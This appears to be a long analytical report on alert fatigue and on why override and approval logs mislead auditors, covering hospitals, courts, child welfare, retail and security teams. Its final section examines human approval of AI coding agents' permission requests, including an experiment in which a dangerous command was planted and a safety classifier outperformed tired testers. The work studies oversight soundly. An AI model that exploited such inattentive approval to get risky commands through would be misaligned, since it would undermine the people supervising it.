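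An earlier FAA study shows how easily a log of responses to alerts could mislead an auditor. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) analysed 607 conflict alerts along with voice recordings. At centres that handle aircraft en route between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts, yet none of these cases involved an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The study estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, including technically valid alerts that gave controllers no useful information.

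The most likely explanation is that controllers have their own view of the traffic. They watch the aircraft on radar and plan ahead, so an alert often concerns a situation they have already handled or judged safe. This fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished once students could check for themselves. Ruskin and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2009 study, credit controllers' professionalism and constant engagement. They also report a suggestion, also made by Breznitz, that false alarms can sometimes improve people's awareness of a situation. A false conflict alert might do this by drawing a controller's attention to two aircraft worth watching.

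The study was a limited test. It compared only five facilities, according to its conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), so it could have missed a modest effect. Even where false alerts were most common, 42% of alerts were true, about five times the hospital detector's share. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that so many unnecessary alerts could desensitise controllers. The FAA had requested their research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

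Wickens and colleagues also found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. The controllers' own view of the traffic was probably least helpful in these cases, so it is doubtful that people with no such view would do as well. A doctor who has just examined a patient can judge a sepsis alert much as a controller judges a conflict alert, but a clerk who knows only that software has flagged a payment is closer to the students who could not check.

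## Hospital records of ignored alerts

Doctors can often judge an alert for themselves, and hospital records show that they reject most of the alerts they get. When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and interrupts with a warning if the drug may be unsafe because of another medicine, an allergy or weak kidneys. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor still has to decide whether to take a machine's advice, and the hospital logs the decision.

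Heleen van der Sijs explains in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009) that she came to study these warnings after doctors complained to her about useless alerts. She was leading the introduction of an ordering system at a Rotterdam hospital, and the doctors admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings.

### Where the figure of 49–96% comes from

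Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49–96% of alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues, reprinted in her thesis. They found nine studies that reported override rates, all published between 2000 and 2004.

Both ends of the range match figures for particular kinds of alert, not a typical hospital's overall rate. The 96% matches one study's figure for interaction warnings of medium severity. The 49% matches the first figure in a five-year series on allergy warnings in Boston, which ended at 73%. Eight of the nine studies gave a combined rate for all the alerts they covered, and these rates ranged from 55% to 94%. Rates for some kinds of alert were below the quoted range. For example, doctors at a hospital in Birmingham overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses.

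Override rates in newer records also exceed the range. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient wards there had 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

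Doctors sometimes ignore a smaller share of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors in practices linked to two Harvard hospitals accepted 40% of drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. Those practices had screened out unimportant alerts. Rates vary this widely mostly because hospitals switch on different alerts, so they are a poor guide to how attentive doctors are in general.

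### More alerts and repeated alerts

Alert fatigue could come from having too much to sort through, or from seeing the same alert so often that it loses its effect. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

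Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. For a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders, that would mean accepting 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

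The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. These annual counts are a crude measure of workload because they don't distinguish calm periods from busy ones, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also compared clinicians with one another, so the results don't show that a given clinician would accept more reminders if the software sent fewer.

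Evidence from hospitals that cut their alerts can also mislead. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept 7 of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86% even if nobody had become more attentive.

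Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, which left little room for acceptance to fall further. When a warning was repeated for the same patient in the same year, the chance of an override was 99.9% if the clinician had overridden it the first time and 58.4% if the clinician had accepted it. A clinician who has thought about a drug combination once has no reason to think it through again at every renewal, so ten overrides in the log may come from one considered decision. The clinician may equally have overridden all ten warnings without considering any of them.

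### How response changes over time

Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders to see whether acceptance would peak early and then decline. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere later in the season.

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found a gradual decline in responses to a single alert. The study tracked 178 physicians for 36 weeks as software prompted them to consider patients for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% per period. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, it started at about 50% and was still 35% at the end, while the rate at which physicians referred patients to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%.

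Sources differ on the length of a period. Health Data Management gives two weeks, while Ancker and colleagues give one week. Two weeks fits the results better. A 50% response rate that fell by 2.7% every two weeks would be about 31% after 36 weeks, compared with 19% if it fell by 2.7% every week.

The physicians still responding at the end had become much less likely to refer anyone. They may have been answering the prompt without considering the patient, or have run out of suitable patients willing to take part. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The New York clinicians typically received more than 5,000 alerts a year, so any loss of responsiveness could have happened long before the six new reminders arrived.

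Over longer periods, override rates have risen at some hospitals, as in the five-year Boston series. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites another example, in which doctors overrode 86.3% of allergy alerts and the rate increased over time. Rates would also rise if a hospital added alerts every year that were less useful than its existing ones, even if its doctors judged alerts the same way as before.

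Acceptance can also hold steady for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers alerts at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, that interrupted doctors when they prescribed a painkiller such as ibuprofen to someone whose genes slow its breakdown. Acceptance was 60% in 2020, then 64%, 66%, 62% and 60% in the following years. There were only 2,361 alerts in just under five years, so few doctors can have seen them often enough to tire of them. Acceptance also varied widely between departments and between patients.

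| Group | Share of alerts accepted |
|---|---|
| Emergency departments | 96% |
| Inpatient wards | 86% |
| Orthopaedics | 69% |
| Family and internal medicine | 48% |
| Rheumatology | 43% |
| *Patients with no earlier prescription for these painkillers* | 96% |
| *Last prescription more than 409 days earlier* | 71% |
| *Last prescription within 409 days* | 25% |

The researchers chose the 409-day boundary because it separated accepted alerts from overridden ones in their data, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the last two rows. The general pattern is still well supported. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already taken the drug. Prescribers seem to treat a patient's past use of a drug as better evidence than a general warning, and they are often right to do so.

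A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that doctors were paying attention either. The Sanford alert was set to remove the painkiller unless the doctor chose otherwise, so doctors who took the quickest way past it were counted as accepting it. Some of the 96% acceptance rate for new patients could reflect doctors approving the change by reflex.

### When experts review the overrides

Researchers check whether overrides are justified by having pharmacists or doctors read the patients' charts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate, even though a manager would suspect these prescribers first. Many of the other 158 overrides put patients at risk of serious harm, including sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

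Studies differ widely in the share of overrides that experts judge appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a range of 29.4% to 100%. In two studies of intensive care units, both begun in 2016, experts judged overrides of interaction alerts appropriate in 82% of cases in one and none in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the gaps between studies probably reflect different alerts and criteria.

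Many alerts give doctors little reason to comply. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 cases of 20 frequently overridden alerts and found only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382, so even if all 28 relevant alerts were among the other 182, doctors went along with at least 154 irrelevant ones.

Chart reviews test whether an override was defensible, not whether the doctor thought about the alert. If 90% of a hospital's alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who closes every alert unread will have a record of 90% appropriate overrides, and a higher share of irrelevant alerts would raise that figure.

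Overrides sometimes harm patients, but this is uncommon. In three early studies that van der Sijs reviewed, between 2.3% and 6% of overrides were followed by an adverse event. In the two studies that assessed preventability, few or none of these events were preventable. Poly and colleagues list five studies in which inappropriate overrides increased harm. The list somewhat overstates the case, because it includes the early allergy study in which, according to van der Sijs, none of the adverse events could have been prevented.

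### False alarms about allergies

The Alabama allergy records show that bad alerts can explain much of a very high override rate. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy. The rest fired because the drug belonged to the same class or a related group. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

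Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital may be able to safely suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure has better support because, in the additional 18% of cases, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction.

Even so, false alarms don't explain everything in these records. If prescribers were checking each case, they should have been more cautious with patients who had no record of taking the drug. They overrode 98.8% of alerts for those patients, compared with 98.9% for patients who had taken it. The rate was 98.5% for reactions classed as potentially life-threatening and 98.9% for milder ones. Disengagement would produce rates like these, which hardly vary with the patient's history or the danger. It is hard to believe that careful judgement would do the same, although some doctors may have known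 of earlier doses given elsewhere or judged correctly that a related drug was safe.

The reasons prescribers selected don't show whether they considered the alerts. The most common, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

### Overriding the alert but taking the advice

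In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,243 alerts from a randomised trial in 15 American clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and it proposed a drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and postponed 14.6%.

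| Reason for overriding | Number | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 25% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 24% |
| Other | 81 | 11% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1% |

These are sensible answers to an alert that appears before the consultation begins, since a doctor can't be expected to prescribe before measuring the patient's blood pressure again. One doctor typed only "x", but others typed comments that only make sense if they had read the recommendation, such as "angioedema to ACE!", a warning that the patient had reacted badly to the proposed type of drug.

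The trial provides better evidence than the reasons do, because a comparison group of doctors never saw the alerts. Treatment matched the recommendations in 49.9% of cases when doctors got the alerts and 34.6% when they didn't. Blood pressure also fell more in the alert group. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert, saw the patient and then ordered the recommended treatment. An auditor who looked only at overrides would have counted those doctors as ignoring the advice.

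The same records contain apparent cases of careless approval. In four cases, a doctor seems to have mistakenly ordered a drug through the alert, and the patient pointed out the error. One patient noticed a medicine on their list that they had never taken.

### What the logs leave out

Gaps in override logs can affect the conclusions drawn from them. In the Saudi records, staff had given no reason for 37.7% of overrides. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners, reported that the record software did not keep a doctor's original order when an alert led the doctor to change it. The log therefore omitted the mistakes that the alerts had prevented. About a third of the alerts in that trial led to a changed order.

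The choice of denominator can also create the appearance of fatigue. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a redesigned alert whose weekly firings rose from about 13,000 to more than 42,000. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after the change, but the click rate per alert fell from more than half to about one in seven. An analyst who saw only the per-alert rate might report a collapse in attention, when the rate fell because the software had begun to show the alert several times for each patient.

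Some alerts reach people who can't act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about checking a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. It fired by accident when outpatient staff opened the record, so they were right to close it.

Logs are most informative about attention when researchers can compare alerts of known importance. At the Birmingham hospital, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings and 53% of milder ones, so their responses depended at least partly on what the warnings contained. The flat rates in Alabama suggest the opposite. Neither comparison shows which clicks followed a moment's thought, and a log without dwell times provides no evidence of this.

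### Sepsis alerts

A doctor can look up the interaction that a drug warning describes, but a sepsis alert is a prediction, and checking it may mean going to the bedside and waiting for blood tests.

Epic, whose record software was used in the New York and kidney-disease studies, also supplies hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of the model. It missed most patients who developed sepsis, and most of those it flagged did not have sepsis. The study tested the model's predictions, not doctors' reactions, but a doctor who learned to expect little from such alerts would have been reasonable.

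Doctors engaged much more with TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University that prompted clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. Two 2022 studies, led by Roy Adams and Katharine Henry, reported that clinicians evaluated the large majority of alerts and that patients were less likely to die when their alerts were confirmed promptly. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but response times were not randomly assigned, so prompt confirmation may still have been more common where the illness was easier to recognise or the ward was better staffed.

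A missing response is harder to interpret. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* tested whether intensive care staff would acknowledge severe sepsis alerts faster in the record software than by text pager, but clinicians acknowledged too few alerts to tell. The four who came to a feedback session mentioned alert fatigue, interruptions and too much information. The researchers also noted that trainee doctors had little interest in using the software or taking part in the study, so an unacknowledged alert did not mean nobody was treating the patient.

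Recent studies of continuous monitoring describe similar problems, although the devices do not necessarily use AI. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff exposed to many false alarms came to ignore alerts, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse. In some hospitals, staff switched the alarms off.

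New alerts also compete with existing ones. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a heart-failure trial, run in 2023, in which software prompted doctors to enrol suitable patients. On days when doctors saw one of these prompts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts. They enrolled patients from 23 of 145 eligible admissions. A hospital that tests a new AI warning with staff who see few other alerts could therefore get a much better response than it will on an ordinary ward.

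## Records from courts, child welfare, business and security teams

Hospital logs record what doctors did with an alert, but seldom what they would have done if the alert had been different, which is the test of whether they were paying attention to it. Courts and public agencies have sometimes made that comparison possible unintentionally, for example when a law introduced a score on a known date or a software fault displayed the wrong number. Researchers can use these natural experiments to learn things about attention that they can't learn from counting overrides.

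### Kentucky judges and the bail score

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but judges could override it.

In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger for defendants whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the rise had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges were going back to their "prior ways".

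The early rise shows that the reform changed decisions, but not that judges were reading the scores. Kentucky introduced the mandatory score and the push towards release together, so a judge could have responded to the push while ignoring the score. The larger effect for low and moderate ratings fits a response to the score, but many of those defendants would also have looked safe to a judge who never saw it. The effect may have faded because judges stopped looking at the score, or because they looked at it and disagreed. Other changes in Kentucky's courts over the nearly five years compared could also have affected the results.

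### Virginia judges and a ticked box

Virginia's records allow a better test. In July 2002, the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score fell below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative, such as probation or, for some defendants facing prison, a shorter jail term. The state wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders this way.

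Judges could ignore the tick without having to record that they had done so. They had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the guidelines, and the tick widened the range of sentences that counted as inside. A judge who jailed a low-risk offender for the usual term was still complying. The state's official compliance rate stayed at around 80% from the 2000 fiscal year onwards, both before and after the score was introduced.

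Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted 44% of the offenders recommended for diversion. They also diverted 16% of the offenders who had no recommendation, so an auditor who credited the score with every recommended diversion could overstate its effect. To isolate the recommendation's effect, the researchers compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off, and so were recommended for diversion, with those who scored just above it. The two groups were alike in age, criminal record and recommended sentence, so any sudden difference in their treatment probably came from the diversion recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

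Judges therefore responded to the recommendation at first. When the comparison was repeated for successive two-year periods, the effect was largest in the first two full years, smaller a year later, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most periods after that. Meanwhile, the share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell only gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later ones.

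So the usage record still showed judges "following" more than a third of the recommendations when there was little sign that the recommendations were changing anything. Disengaged judges would produce the same record, because some of the people they would have diverted anyway have a tick on their worksheet. This doesn't prove that the judges had disengaged, since the estimates for single periods are imprecise and apply only to offenders near the cut-off. The tick may still have mattered for people with very low scores.

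It is also unclear whose attention had lapsed. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often agreed on the sentence in advance. The score was available during those negotiations, but court staff calculated it for only about 70% of the offenders who seemed eligible. Officials told the researchers that staff were less likely to calculate a score when the prosecutor had already settled on a sentence.

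### What judges did with their discretion

The reform did not reduce incarceration overall. Judges gave shorter sentences to low-risk offenders and longer ones to high-risk offenders, and the two changes cancelled out. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which low-risk offenders also received markedly less jail time.

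Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were more lenient with young offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added nine. Yet among offenders with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6–7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. If judges had complied fully, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders', but it rose by 4.

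Judges have a respectable reason to depart from the score for young offenders, because courts have long treated youth as reducing blame, while the score measures only the risk of reoffending. The online appendix to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compares offenders who had the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence. Young offenders' sentences were about 23% shorter than older offenders'. Black offenders' sentences were about 13% longer than other offenders', which is harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac also built their own prediction of reoffending and found no sign that judges departed from the score because they had better information about risk.

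These patterns are evidence that judges considered the defendant, but none of them shows that judges weighed the score before rejecting it. A judge who never read the worksheet and sentenced young people leniently out of habit would depart from the score in the same cases as a judge who read it and thought that youth mattered more.

Counting departures can also miss a strong response to a score. Virginia used another score for people convicted of sexual offences, which could only extend the upper end of the recommended range. After its introduction in 2001, sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Judges gave longer sentences to offenders with high scores, but they cut sentences even more for those with low scores, apparently because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Several judges told the researchers that it was useful to be able to point to a low score if someone they had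 treated leniently reoffended. Counting overrides would have missed this response because the worksheet made no recommendation for judges to override.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the nonviolent score would have reduced incarceration but led to harsher sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges' departures from the score were a failure or a success of oversight depends partly on how much weight one gives to those harsher sentences.

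### When a fault made the scores wrong

The best evidence that people can depart from advice for good reasons comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. From August 2016, software gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

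For a time, the software calculated some scores from wrong data, because live database queries returned zeros for facts that the county held, such as a family's history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to separate the score on the screen from the risk that the records implied, which normally go together. No researcher could ethically have arranged this, since it would have meant showing false scores to people handling reports of child abuse.

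Cases with similar displayed scores had different chances of investigation depending on whether the score was right, so staff were not following the display blindly.

| Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, other cases | about 30% |
| Labelled mandatory, all cases | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
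| Should have been labelled mandatory, before the software | 58% |
| Should have been labelled mandatory, after the software | 71% |

Investigators' later decisions suggest that the staff were right. Among the cases that staff screened in with a displayed score of 11–15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except among the very highest scores, they screened in overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

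Taken alone, the comparison of right and wrong scores has the same weakness as the evidence on lenient judges, because a worker who never looked at the score and judged every call on its merits would pass the test. The last two rows of the table show that not all staff ignored the scores. Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the software arrived, but they shifted their investigations towards the cases with high correct scores. So the hotline as a whole used the scores and also resisted many of the wrong ones. But the figures combine all staff, so the same totals could come from a mixture of people who trusted the score and people who ignored it.

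Among cases that should have been labelled mandatory, staff screened in roughly the same share however low the displayed score was. That makes it odd that the share rose so much when the software was introduced. Having a score at all may have prompted staff to look harder at families' records, but the study can't test that.

Some recalculated scores also differed from the displayed ones because information about a case had changed since the call, such as which adult was the suspected abuser. If investigations prompted some of these changes, a case might have a higher recalculated score partly because staff had screened it in. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates probably affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

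The conditions favoured the hotline staff. They heard the call or read the report, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned the job before the software existed. They therefore had their own basis for judging a case, like the air traffic controllers who already had their own view of the traffic when an alert sounded. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

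Good overrides can hide a fault as effectively as careless approvals. The software showed staff only a score, not the facts behind it, so a worker who rejected a score could not see that one of its inputs was wrongly set to zero. Her override could protect the child, but it would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the software had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

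### Retail and customer service

Businesses can run experiments on their own staff, which public agencies rarely do. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes one at Tapestry, a New York fashion group whose product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each shop. Some allocators received recommendations from a model whose workings they could inspect, and others from a machine-learning model they couldn't interpret. Allocators were more willing to accept the machine-learning model's recommendations.

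According to the researchers, allocators who could inspect a model examined its reasoning and sometimes overruled it. Those with the opaque model accepted more of its advice because they knew their peers had helped develop and test it. A manager looking at acceptance rates would conclude that allocators were more engaged with the opaque model, even though the ones overruling the inspectable model were examining its reasoning. Their overrides weren't necessarily wise, since people who can see how a model works also have more chances to correct things that weren't wrong.

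Skilled workers often prefer their own judgement. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this, including a 2023 study by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca of managers at the fashion chain Zara who set clearance prices for whole countries. The paper's own experiment was at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where customer service agents often handle several chats at once. The company randomly gave some agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents could use, edit or disregard the draft.

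Random access made the groups comparable, but the agents chose when to use the assistant. Comparing chats in which they used it with chats in which they didn't would mix the assistant's effect with the agents' reasons for turning to it. The researchers instead used a standard correction:

effect of use = effect of access / increase in use caused by access

For example, if access raised the average customer rating by 0.03 points and led agents to use the assistant in 60% of chats, the effect of use would be 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05 points. If the company logs use, this calculation can correct for the dilution that low uptake causes.

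On average, the assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but it did not significantly change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained the most. Agents whose earlier ratings were in the top fifth used the assistant less, followed it less closely and were more sceptical of its output in a survey. Even so, their ratings fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

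Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted good agents' routines. When top agents used it, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Over-reliance is an unlikely cause because they used the assistant less. But the correction assumes that access affects a chat only if the agent uses the assistant. If a top agent reads a draft, rejects it and loses track of the conversation, the correction attributes the harm to the chats in which she did use the assistant. So a company shouldn't assume that advice is harmless when its best staff ignore it.

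### Security alerts that analysts label themselves

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers for signs of intrusion. Software raises alerts, which analysts investigate or close. Alert fatigue particularly complicates measurement here, because the analyst who responds to an alert often also decides whether to record it as false.

Suppose software raises 1,000 alerts in a week, of which 50 point to real problems. Careful analysts confirm the 50 and close the other 950 as false, so the recorded share of false alarms is 95%. If tired analysts close half of the real alerts unread, and choose "false positive" because it is the quickest option, the share rises to 97.5%. The software has not changed, but it now appears slightly noisier, and the number of confirmed incidents has halved. A manager could easily respond by making the software less sensitive,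 which would remove some real alerts as well as false ones.

A high measured load may be a cause of inattention, a result of it, or both. An outside check on a random sample of closed alerts would help distinguish these possibilities by showing how many alerts marked false were real.

A security team could also learn from its own software faults, as Allegheny County did. If an update gave some serious alerts a low severity label for a week, the team could later work out the correct labels and compare how analysts had treated the mislabelled alerts and the ones correctly labelled low. Analysts who read the alerts would have investigated the mislabelled ones more often, while those who sorted by label alone would have treated both kinds the same. The log alone would not reveal the second group, because all of their decisions would look correct in it.

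## Approval of AI agents' actions: an experiment and usage data

The record of an AI agent's permission requests is much like a log of security alerts, a long list in which nearly all the entries have the same answer. A company that makes an agent can also deliberately change a request to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic did this with its coding agent, Claude Code, and in August 2026 it began taking most permission decisions away from users.

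### How one task becomes dozens of requests

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can search and read files without asking, because that changes nothing. If a programmer asks it to fix a failing test, it might search the project, read some files, edit one, install a missing package, run the test, get a new error and try again. Each attempt can therefore bring several requests, and a day's work can bring dozens or hundreds.

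Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run commands and edit files without asking inside a restricted area called a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that need approval, such as editing files elsewhere or using a blocked network connection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox. With manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone.

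Most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If the command starts a script, the user approves whatever the script contains, and could read the whole request without knowing what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

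### What users of Claude Code approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to it. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, while most commands are routine steps in work the user has already requested.

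The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, as is the Spanish police officers' 95%. In OpenAI's snapshot, an automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests (99%), although that product has different rules about when to ask for approval.

Users' settings are better evidence, because nobody can examine a request that never appears.

| Claude Code setting | Share |
|---|---|
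| Interactive sessions that start with permission requests switched off | 25% |
| Users who have switched requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| – rule allows any shell command | 5% |
| – rule allows any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent | 43% |

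Shell commands are text instructions to the computer's operating system, and they can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic does not make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all command-line users or only of those who had written a rule, so either about a quarter or nearly half of command-line users had given the agent standing permission to run almost anything. The figures on rules are from June 2026, when the share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

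The 97% approval rate excludes commands covered by standing permissions. Once a user has permanently allowed a kind of command, the agent no longer requests approval for it, so the remaining requests should be less routine.

The Decoder, describing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did this more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes. Some may have switched from approving individual steps to watching for signs of trouble.

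### One dangerous command in each session

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

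The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
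| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added very little as a second check. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even the early rate was low compared with models of reviewer fatigue, which often start with a person who catches nearly everything. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People who approve quickly get through more requests, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

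It also does not report how often testers refused ordinary requests, which matters for judging whether they were disengaged. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, a 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands means the content had some influence. The 5% rate late in a session would be close to the 3% expected if they refused requests at random.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers. The code wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might well have caught more on their own projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.

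Anthropic sells the product that the results favour, and it does not say how many different commands it used in the experiment. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% catch rate is weak evidence of how well it catches dangerous commands in general. But the testers' circumstances do not easily explain the gap between them and the classifier, because even if they had caught three times as many commands, they would have caught fewer than half as many as the classifier did.

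### Harm in real sessions

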